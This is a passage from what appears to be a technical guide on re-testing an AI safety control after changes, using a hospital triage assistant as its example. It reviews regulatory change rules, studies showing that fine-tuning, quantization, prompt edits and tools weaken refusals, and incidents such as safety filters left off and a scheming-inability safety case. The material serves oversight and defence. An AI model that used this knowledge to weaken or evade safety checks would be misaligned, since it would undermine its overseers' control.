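| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates | A sealed set of new emergencies, the 1% limits on misses and false alarms, and a way to restore the old version |
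| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and how the changes affect one another | The risk that better results in English hide worse ones in other languages |

The protocol has to state acceptance criteria before the maker trains the new version. If a version fails them, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The planned changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so the maker of the hospital's device couldn't use the plan to add diagnosis of skin conditions from photographs. A change to the plan itself would generally need a new submission.

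Of these rules, this one comes closest to the practice AI controls need, because both the change and its pass mark are fixed in advance. But approving the plan doesn't provide the test cases, and the hospital receives barely enough emergencies each quarter for one new sealed test set.

Repeated updates, like repeated attempts at one test, also give bad versions more chances to pass. The maker could limit the number of updates in the plan or use a stricter test for each.

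A maker could also write a plan so vague that almost any change would fit. The FDA insists that planned changes be specific and verifiable, which should prevent this, but how well it does so depends on the reviewers. "Improving the model with new data" would be too broad. A plan that named the data source, the part to be retrained and the limit for each patient group would let a reviewer see what the maker was allowed to change.

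### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

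The Act states that changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the original assessment and the technical documentation. This is more permissive than ISO/IEC TR 5469, which largely rules out AI that keeps learning in use.

Disputes will often be about whether a change affects compliance. A provider that set a 1% limit under Article 9(8) can test the new version against that limit. If the provider promised only "appropriate" accuracy, it can argue that almost any result complies. Numerical thresholds therefore make it easier both to judge the first release and to identify a substantial modification.

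The Act also transfers the provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. If the hospital bought such a system, its IT department could make the hospital the provider without realising it, by editing prompts as routine maintenance. Like the Act's testing rules, these duties don't apply yet.

### Software updates in vehicles

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates for vehicles. An authority must approve the design of each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. Because an update sent over the internet can then alter thousands of approved cars overnight, the regulation requires the manufacturer to have a certified software update management system. The certificate lasts up to three years.

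For each update, the manufacturer must determine and record whether it affects any type-approved system, any other system needed for safe operation, or any function the vehicle had when it was approved or registered. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must obtain an extension or a new approval before releasing it. An identification number links the approved software to the vehicle, and the manufacturer changes that number when a modification leads to an extension or new approval. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

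A hospital could ask its AI supplier for the same two things: an identifier that changes when the model changes, and a working way to restore the previous version. The regulation would help less in choosing a test, because it doesn't set a failure rate for vehicle software.

The rules for AI in vehicles are stricter about what counts as a change. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it goes back into operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's summary of the specification mentions no exemption for small changes.

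Abbaspour and colleagues also show how a change can go unexamined because engineers have classified the part as unimportant to safety. Their example is a module that judges whether a car is on a motorway where hands-off driving is allowed. Under the usual functional safety analysis, the module needs no safety integrity level, since the driver remains responsible for the car. But if it mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, the car may offer hands-off driving where it can't steer safely. A company that examined only changes to parts classified as safety-critical would not examine an update to this module. At the hospital, the routing rules and the advice leaflets are the parts most likely to be missed for this reason.

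### How the tests compare

The table shows what each set of rules looks at when a maker or owner decides how to treat a change.

| Rules | Change of intended use | New hazard | Effect on a safety function | Departure from an approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Can prompt a modification request | Part of the impact analysis | Main test; leads back to an earlier phase | No such test |
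| IEC 61511 | Examined through the hazard analysis | Part of the impact analysis | Main test, except for like-for-like replacement | No such test |
| IEC 62304 | Can change the safety class | Examined in every class | Effect on existing risk controls examined in classes B and C | No such test |
| FDA rules on software changes | New submission if the change is major | New submission if significant harm is possible | New submission if a control for significant harm is new or altered | Ordinary questions apply to changes outside the plan |
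| EU AI Act | Substantial modification | Matters if it affects compliance | Matters if it affects compliance | A planned change is not substantial |
| UN Regulation 156 | New or altered functions recorded | Effect on safe operation assessed | Approval extended or renewed if the update affects it | No such test |

Suppose the supplier retrains the hospital's classifier on new messages and leaves its purpose unchanged. Under the IEC standards, the change affects a safety function, so the engineers repeat the verification. The FDA would probably expect a new submission unless an approved plan covered the retraining. The EU Act would require a new conformity assessment only if the retraining was unplanned and affected compliance. The supplier would still need to test the new version even if no new submission or assessment were required.

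It is less clear whether the added line asking for shorter replies needs new testing. Under most of these rules, the decision depends on someone judging beforehand whether the change could matter. An engineer can usually judge a change of relay from its data sheet, and a change to ordinary software by tracing which parts of the program use the altered line. Nobody can trace a sentence in a prompt through a language model this way, so the hospital may have to run a test to find out whether the change requires testing.

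## Evidence that small changes alter an AI system's safety behaviour

Researchers have run many tests on language models in which they change one part and count how often the model still refuses harmful requests. Some small changes had large effects and others had none, and the size of a change did not reliably predict its effect. Most of the studies used open models, whose weights anyone can download, and measured refusals, so their results apply most directly to controls that depend on a language model's own behaviour. There is much less evidence about controls like the hospital's separate classifier.

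### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a task. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that it can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless. After they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, its rate of harmful answers to a set of forbidden requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing refusals into the training data only partly helped, as GPT-3.5's rate was still 21.8% with 250 refusals and 22.1% with 1,000.

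Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found the same weakness in newer models. Of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, 84 had a rate of compliance with harmful requests at least ten percentage points higher than the original model's. In the main experiment, on seven of the models, compliance rose by at least that much in 54 of 63 versions trained on general instructions or coding examples, but in only 3 of 42 trained on maths problems or medical exam questions. All three were versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on maths, and their compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. A rule that exempted "narrow" training data from testing would therefore have missed a large increase in harmful compliance in one of the seven models.

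Repeating the same training also gives different results. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed. The three versions typically differed by about 5 points, and in one case by 26. The hospital's supplier could therefore retrain a model with the same data and procedure and get a noticeably less safe version.

Cao and colleagues also found that a simple classifier that used the original model's internal activations to separate harmful from harmless requests still worked on every fine-tuned version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. The fine-tuned models still carried this information but acted on it less, so a test of whether a model can recognise a dangerous request cannot replace a test of how it responds to one.

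The evidence on medical fine-tuning is contradictory. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused less often after training on a set of medical questions, but the same questions had almost no effect on that model in Cao and colleagues' experiment. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a harm measure rose by 59.6 points in the medical model UltraMedical and fell by 35.8 points in Aloe-Beta, a medical model whose developers had included safety examples. The fall is less impressive than it looks because Aloe-Beta was compared with a base model that scored 59.7%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, with UltraMedical safer than its original model and Aloe less safe.

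Differences between the tests probably explain much of this. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), for example, used Japanese medical conversations and gave two medical versions of Qwen3 safety scores of 4.50 and 4.85, compared with 5.60 and 6.40 for the originals. The hospital can't assume that a model will do well on its patients' messages because it passed one medical safety test.

### Compression to lower precision

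Developers often make a model cheaper to run by quantizing it, which means storing its weights less precisely, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. At 8 bits, the effect on refusals seems to be small. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found no significant change in three small models.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar null result for false alarms. On average, models refused 18.6% of safe requests at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. Some individual models changed much more at 4 bits. One small Qwen model's refusal rate on safe requests rose by 22.4 percentage points, and another's fell by 15.2.

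Tests of general quality can miss changes in safety behaviour. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six models. In ten, answer quality held up or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. Most of the ten used one of two popular 4-bit methods. Another family of formats, at 5 to 8 bits, changed refusals by less than three points, according to an AI judge's labels.

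Kaya's experiment helps explain why studies of 4-bit models disagree. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at recognising harm. The 4-bit version of a Qwen model complied more often than the original in a test that supplied the first words of a compliant answer.

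Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would do the same by adding random errors of equal size to the weights. Their effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour, and a different 4-bit format affected neither model. The effect therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, so a buyer can't predict it from the label "4-bit".

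In Kaya's 8-bit results, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, although the overall rates barely moved. So when a team re-runs a list of old failures, one emergency that the old version caught and the new one misses is worth investigating, but it doesn't show that the new version is worse overall.

### System prompt edits

Controlled evidence about system prompts is scarcer. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to between 1.8% and 5.5% of the same requests. They attribute the difference to the system prompts that came with each dataset. Most other evidence comes from incidents.

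*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes the closest match to the hospital's proposed line asking for shorter replies. Engineers added an instruction to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, limiting final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline. After users complained, the engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in coding ability. Although that test did not measure safety, the result shows that a harmless-looking style instruction can affect the substance of the work. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

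A prompt can also change without anyone editing it. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic and extremist posts on X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the posts to an update in code outside the model, which had restored withdrawn instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes one instruction that described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

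Checking the stored prompt file might not have been enough, because other code added the instructions. It is safer to compare the complete text that reaches the model with the approved text. Sending a few deliberately offensive posts through the whole system before release would probably also have exposed the problem.

### Tools, retrieved documents and memory

Giving a model tools can change which requests it refuses. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what five models refused in conversation with what they did when they could operate other software. In the worst cases, a model's behaviour differed for up to 66% of the requests it had refused in conversation. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone had told the model to use it. If the hospital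 let its assistant change appointments, it would also need to retest conversations unrelated to appointments.

Retrieved documents can have a similar effect. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that even one harmless document could markedly alter a model's safety behaviour, and that adding more made harmful answers more likely. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) tested five models in eight set-ups and found that an added safety instruction usually restored only some of the lost refusals. Retrieved text can also make models refuse harmless questions, as *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes.

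These studies mostly compare models with and without retrieval. They don't show what happens when a department rewrites one leaflet in a system that already uses retrieval, which is the change a hospital will make most often.

Web search makes such changes harder to control, because strangers write the documents the model retrieves. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of a fault in Grok 4 that appeared the same month as the offensive posts. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as its name. The hospital could not have predicted this from any record of changes to the model or prompt.

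Memory has received less attention, and the best-documented case is another fault in Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers intended to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A programming error caused the software to delete it again at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the error. The hospital's assistant could easily have the same fault, since patients often reply hours later, and single-message tests would never detect it.

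### Sampling and effort settings

There is good evidence that sampling settings affect individual answers, but much less on whether they change the overall failure rate. Kaya found that sampling changed even more verdicts than 4-bit compression did. The hospital can't infer from this whether a higher setting would raise its miss rate from 1% to 1.1% or to 3%.

Many newer models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium to reduce delays. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at medium, but the company judged the faster replies to be worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision. The company had measured the loss but apparently had not set a limit on how much it would accept, so better tests alone would not have prevented this.

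### Updates by the provider

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The share of sensitive questions answered fell from 21.0% to 5.0% for GPT-4 and rose from 2.0% to 8.0% for GPT-3.5. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine newer models on the same 40 scenarios as their predecessors. Violations became less common in five and more common in four, so newer models still need to be tested.

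Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions with different dates in their names, so a customer could have avoided the change by staying on the earlier version. Other names point to whichever version the provider currently prefers. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested a ChatGPT-5 model through one such name in October 2025, using conversations in which a simulated user showed signs of delusion or believed in conspiracies. They compared their results with another project's from August. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was about ten times as strong as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October, helpful behaviour was the stronger by about the same factor. The comparison used only 14 conversations, but the change was very large, and GPT-4o showed no such reversal over the same period.

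Kirgis and colleagues also found that the ChatGPT website behaved differently from the programming interface (API) that researchers normally test. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. That is another reason for the hospital to test the service in the form its patients use.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints (the addresses where customers' software reaches a model) for over four months to find out how often providers change models without notice (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They detected 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all affected open models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights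 are public.

This check costs about 14 cents a year for each endpoint, but only some providers return the probabilities it needs. It also can't show whether a change came from the weights or the hardware, or whether it made the model less safe. It works best as a trigger for a proper safety test.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers in *Silent Updates*. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in its safety report. Only five documented a model name that always refers to the same version. If the hospital's supplier is not one of those five, the hospital may be unable to keep to an approved baseline without a special contract.

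### Serving software

Serving software can also change a model's behaviour while the weights and prompt stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults from August and September 2025. One was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests until an apparently unrelated change in load balancing raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

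The third fault appeared after engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper error in how the software selected the next token. The error appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, so a test on a small separate server could easily have missed it. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

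Suppose a routing fault affected 0.8% of the hospital's messages and made the control miss every emergency among them. That would add 16 missed emergencies a year, most of the 20 allowed. The 299-case test would detect the fault about 91% of the time if the hospital ran it through the live service, but never if the hospital used a test server with correct routing.

Engineers also compress the cache where serving software stores intermediate results from the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests with the normal cache, 72.2% at 8 bits and 71.6% at 3 bits, but only 13.4% at 2 bits. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% at 4 bits, but the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused. New refusals of other requests offset most of this loss, so a check of the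 total refusal rate alone could miss it.

The table brings together the seven incidents for which the companies published a cause. The last column is partly a judgement made with hindsight.

| Incident | What changed | Time until stopped or fixed | Test that would probably have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | Withdrawn instructions returned | 16 hours | Comparison of the complete prompt with the approved text |
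| Claude, August 2025 | Requests went to the wrong servers | 30 days for the main fix | Fixed test cases sent regularly through the live service |
| Claude, August 2025 | A wrong setting corrupted answers | 8 days | Automatic search for unexpected characters |
| Claude, August 2025 | New code for choosing tokens exposed an older error | 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | Comparison with an exact calculation under live conditions |
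| Claude Code, March 2026 | Lower default effort | 34 days | Hard tasks at both settings, with a limit set beforehand |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Software kept deleting earlier reasoning | 15 days | Long conversations that resume after an hour |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | New instruction to write less | 4 days | The wider tests that Anthropic ran afterwards |

User complaints prompted the investigations that uncovered all six of Anthropic's problems. The company describes them as losses of quality and gives no figures for safety, so its account does not show that they were safety failures. However, a control that relied on the affected models could have become less reliable without its owner knowing.

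### Which changes matter most

This ranking gives most weight to changes for which several studies found large effects. The order of the middle rows is debatable.

| Rank | Change | Strength of the evidence | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning | Strong, from many models and several research groups | Often more than 10 points, sometimes over 50, sometimes almost none |
| 2 | Adding tools or retrieval | Fairly strong on direction, weaker on typical size | Large in some models |
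| 3 | Compression to 4 bits or fewer | Fairly strong, though studies disagree on direction | From almost none to 68 points |
| 4 | Provider's update | Strong that behaviour differs between versions, weaker for silent updates | Sometimes large, in either direction |
| 5 | System prompt edit | Mostly incidents | From slight to severe |
| 6 | Serving software | Well-documented faults but few measurements of safety | Mostly unknown |
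| 7 | Sampling settings | Weak for overall failure rates | Unknown |

Compression to 8 bits is the best candidate for a lighter test, since studies by several groups found that it had little effect on overall rates. A low rank doesn't justify a lighter test for serving software or sampling settings, because few researchers have measured how these affect safety.

The evidence has two other large gaps. Most of the controlled experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may be more robust or may fail in different ways. Researchers also usually change one thing at a time, whereas a real update may change the weights, prompt and serving software on the same day.

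Nobody can yet say how often an ordinary change does harm, because companies tend to publish a post-mortem after customers complain and rarely report the changes that had no effect. A hospital could record the result of every test it runs after a change, including tests that find no effect. After a few years, it would know which kinds of change had affected its own safety control and could adjust its list of triggers.

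## Writing the trigger list and deciding how much to re-test

A hospital writing its first trigger list has no such records, so it has to work out from its system's design which changes could affect the emergency control. It also has to limit how often it re-tests. One sealed set of 459 emergencies supports five pass-or-fail attempts, so the hospital, with about 2,000 emergencies a year, could run roughly 20 full re-tests a year, even if it used every emergency for testing. It would soon use up those re-tests if it ran one every time a leaflet was edited.

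### A fingerprint of the approved baseline

The hospital can detect almost any edit by recording a hash of every part of the approved baseline. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and the same file always gives the same string. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in a prompt changes the string completely, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

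The engineers hash each part separately and list the results in one file. They then hash that list to get a single fingerprint for the whole configuration. A small program repeats the calculation on the live system whenever the service starts, and perhaps every hour after that. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the separate hashes show which part changed.

Some parts need care:

- **Prompt:** The patient's name and the date differ in every conversation, so the engineers hash the complete text that the model receives for one invented patient. This also reveals instructions that other code adds, as happened with Grok.
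- **Leaflets:** Each document gets its own hash, so a rewrite shows up as one changed line.
- **Settings:** The operating point, permissions, routing rules and sampling settings go into files that the engineers hash like any other.
- **Serving software:** The hash covers the whole software package, including its libraries. The engineers record the type of hardware in words.

A fingerprint covers only the routes that someone thought to include. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap lasted 11 months. A fingerprint taken only from the public service could have matched throughout that time. The hospital therefore needs a separate fingerprint for each route into the system, including any page staff use for testing.

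### When a provider hides its version

The hospital can hash its own classifier, but an outside provider may run the language model that writes the replies and update it without notice. The best remedy is a contract that guarantees a fixed version and requires notice before the provider retires it. The contract should define new compression, hardware or serving software as a change.

Without such a contract, the hospital can monitor the model's behaviour. For example, it could send the assistant the same 200 messages every day, chosen because the assistant responds to them with a follow-up question about half the time. The daily share of follow-up questions would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of at most 3.5 percentage points. An alarm set to go off when the share is at least 10.6 points above or below its usual level would give a false alarm about once a year. If an update shifted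 the share by ten points, the alarm would have about a 43% chance of detecting the change on any one day and a 94% chance within five days.

The model may have changed even if the alarm doesn't go off, because an update could leave these 200 replies the same and change others. If the provider won't identify its versions at all, the hospital should assume a change at regular intervals, say every month, and test accordingly.

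### Three classes of change

Once the hospital knows about a change, it classifies the change by what it could affect, not by how much text it alters.

- **Full re-test:** The change could alter the classifier's decisions for the worse, bring in messages that the last test didn't sample, replace a model or give it new powers. The hospital repeats the whole acceptance plan.
- **Partial re-test:** The change could affect what patients write, or how nurses receive and handle alerts, in a way that someone can describe and test.
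- **Record only:** The impact analysis shows that the change can't affect any of these. The hospital files the analysis and runs no test.

If the reviewers disagree, the higher class applies.

| Change to the hospital's assistant | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for the emergency classifier | Full | It may miss phrases that the old one caught |
| New version of the model that writes replies | Full | Its questions influence what patients write next, and new versions can be worse |
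| Operating point raised from 0.3 to 0.5 | Full | Misses would rise to about 2% |
| Operating point lowered from 0.3 to 0.2 | Partial | The classifier can't miss more, but false alarms would triple and nurses might overlook real alerts |
| Access to booking | Full | The assistant might offer a patient with chest pain an appointment next week |
| Spanish-language service | Full, for Spanish messages | The last test included few or none |
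| Prompt line asking for shorter replies | Partial | With fewer follow-up questions, patients may not mention a symptom |
| Rewritten advice leaflet | Partial | Replies that draw on it may change |
| Update to the serving software | Partial | It might cut off or alter messages before the classifier reads them |
| Changed nurse rota | Partial | Alerts may wait longer than ten minutes |
| New colours on the patients' page | Record only | They affect neither the messages nor the alerts |

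The rota isn't in any file that engineers hash, so whoever draws it up has to know that it is on the trigger list. Colour changes are exempt only on the patients' page. On the nurses' alert screen, a new colour could make an urgent message easier to overlook, so it would need a partial re-test.

Testing a change to the serving software takes unusually little work. The engineers run 10,000 stored messages through the old and new software and compare the classifier's scores, which should be the same. Nurses don't have to label any messages, because the engineers are only checking whether the scores changed. If the scores did change and the engineers can't explain why, the new software needs a full re-test.

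### Choosing a partial re-test

The engineers choose the tests by tracing everything that receives the changed part's output. For the prompt instruction to write shorter replies, the path runs from the prompt to the reply, then to the patient's next message, the classifier and the nurse. The patient is easy to leave out because software diagrams don't show patients.

The test has to follow the whole path, so the hospital could script 100 conversations in which the patient starts vaguely and mentions chest pain only when asked. Suppose 96 lead to an alert with the old prompt and 88 with the new one, with ten alerts lost and two gained. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur about 2% of the time, so the hospital should reject the edit or rewrite it.

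Tracing can't find a connection that nobody knows about, so each partial re-test should include a fixed "sentinel" set, say 100 emergencies that the approved version catches, covering every language, route and message length. If a side effect made the control miss 5% of such emergencies, the test would find at least one miss 99.4% of the time. If it made the control miss 1%, that probability would fall to 63%, so the sentinel set is much better for detecting breakages than small declines.

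The hospital also needs to check how well it assigns changes to classes. It can occasionally pick a lightly tested change at random and give it a full re-test. If thirty of these audits find no missed problems, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of its lightly tested changes had a problem that only the full test could detect. Thirty audits would take six years at five a year, and the hospital will have to rely on its judgement in the meantime.

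### Comparing each version with the baseline

A comparison with the previous version helps engineers find the cause of a new failure, because little else has changed, but it can hide a slow decline. Suppose the hospital runs every version on the same 500 emergencies, and each of eight releases misses one that its predecessor caught. One loss and no gains could easily be luck. But the eighth release has eight losses and no gains against the original baseline. If those two versions were equally good, all eight differences would be losses once in 256 times.

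The hospital therefore has to keep the baseline in working order, including its weights, software and settings, and save all its test scores. If a provider has retired the old model, only the stored results remain. A new version should become the baseline only after it passes a full re-test against the same 1% limit.

Small changes also accumulate risk that the comparisons miss. If each lightly tested change has a 2% chance of doing harm that the tests don't catch, the chance that at least one has done so is 18% after ten changes and 33% after 20. The 2% is a guess that the audits can gradually replace, but it is enough to justify a limit of about ten such changes between full re-tests.

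### Triggers that are not edits

A control can also become less reliable, or its test results can go out of date, even when nobody has edited anything. The trigger list therefore needs rules for events other than edits, and each rule must specify a test.

| Event | Hospital's rule | Test it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 12 months since the last full pass | Full re-test with newly collected emergencies |
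| Accumulated small changes | Ten since the last full pass | Full re-test |
| New user group or language | An untested group reaches 0.5% of messages | A test on that group's emergencies, with all its messages going to a nurse until the control passes |
| New attack | Someone reports a way past the control that protects patients' records | The attack and variations on it, then a new timed attempt by skilled testers if any succeeds |
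| Incident | A nurse reports a missed emergency | The same message and 50 rewordings, then a full re-test if the cause affects other kinds of message |
| Capability finding | The model can do something that the hazard analysis had ruled out | A new hazard analysis, then tests of every control it affects |

The 0.5% in the third row corresponds to about ten emergencies a year, if the new group has emergencies as often as other patients. When the control misses 0.5% of the rest, the hospital can't leave more than those ten untested without risking a breach of the 1% limit. A single missed emergency doesn't show that the control has got worse, since a control at that limit misses about 20 a year. The 50 rewordings help to show whether a miss is isolated or part of a blind spot.

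Capability findings are the easiest to overlook. If the provider's model learns to read photographs, patients may start sending pictures of wounds to a classifier that reads only text. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises a similar problem with the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme. Developers work to add many of the abilities that would undermine that argument because they also make a product more useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, and they advise reviewers to ask how long the case is meant to last.

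### Arguing that an updated system is still safe

The hospital can record its reasoning for each release in a short safety case. Lee and colleagues build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence, and one of their four reusable patterns deals with updates and redeployment. For the hospital, the claim might be that version 14 is acceptably safe after the prompt edit. The argument would then need four supporting statements:

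- The fingerprint shows that only the prompt changed.
- The impact analysis names every function that the new prompt could affect.
- Tests show that those functions still meet their limits.
- The baseline's other results still apply.

The last statement is the hardest to support. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, evidence from one configuration cannot be assumed to remain valid after a material change. The hospital should give a reason for each result it carries over. For the classifier's results on single messages, the reason could be that its hash and the mix of patients haven't changed. The hospital has no such reason for results on long conversations, because the new prompt affects every turn.

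### What AI developers have published

Developers' published triggers mostly serve a different purpose, which is to find out whether a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that, from October 2024, the company had to repeat its comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms. The six-month interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

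*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* includes an argument about the wording of the six-month rule. A critic objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. Someone replied that the rule already required an assessment at least every six months. Setting a calendar date would have left less room for dispute.

The current policy has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research. Each Risk Report must cover noteworthy lapses in safeguards since the last one. This requirement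 is useful, but an organisation shouldn't rely on periodic reports to find a missing control, because the contractor filters were off for almost twice the longest interval between reports.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company hasn't already addressed. Examples include new frontier models, significant new features, the release of a model's weights, and updates that add unexpectedly large capabilities. If a model is below the "High" threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, quantizes or distils from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

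That exemption is reasonable for catastrophic misuse, because a model that isn't capable of helping anyone build a weapon still isn't capable of it when it refuses less often. The hospital can't adopt the exemption, because fine-tuning and compression can weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) generally requires a full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. A later version needs another one only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google also believes that this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google compares each later version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that small gains across several versions are counted together, but the framework gives no number for a "material" gain. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety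 Framework v3.1*, a commentary, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the update rules in the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk. This could be further training that changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that increases risk, or a serious incident. Every six months, it also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

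- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

A filter that had stopped working would leave the model's capabilities unchanged, so the six-month check could miss the failure. OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. These resemble the hospital's partial re-tests, but the framework doesn't specify the tests in advance.

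Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in 2024, partly because they can miss emerging risks and partly because its most accurate tests changed so often. The hospital can still name its tests in advance and address these problems by treating the list as a minimum, which testers may add to but not cut.

### Urgent fixes and mislabelled changes

Broad triggers can cause harm by delaying repairs. Suppose a fault raises the hospital's miss rate to 10%, or nearly four missed emergencies a week. If a full re-test of the repair takes three weeks, waiting for it means about 12 missed emergencies and, on average, 0.6 serious harms.

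Releasing updates with too little testing can do far more damage. Barrett and colleagues cite two examples. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

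The hospital can avoid most of this dilemma by preparing fast options before it needs them. It can return to the approved baseline without a new full test, because the fingerprint shows that the configuration is the same, as long as the baseline doesn't have the same fault. It can also test a more cautious operating point alongside the normal one, so engineers can switch to it at once. With an operating point of 0.2, nurses would get about 82 false alarms a day instead of 27, which they could probably manage for a week with extra staff. If only a new repair will help, the engineers can run the sentinel set within minutes, and the responsible person can decide on a waiver while the full re-test continues.

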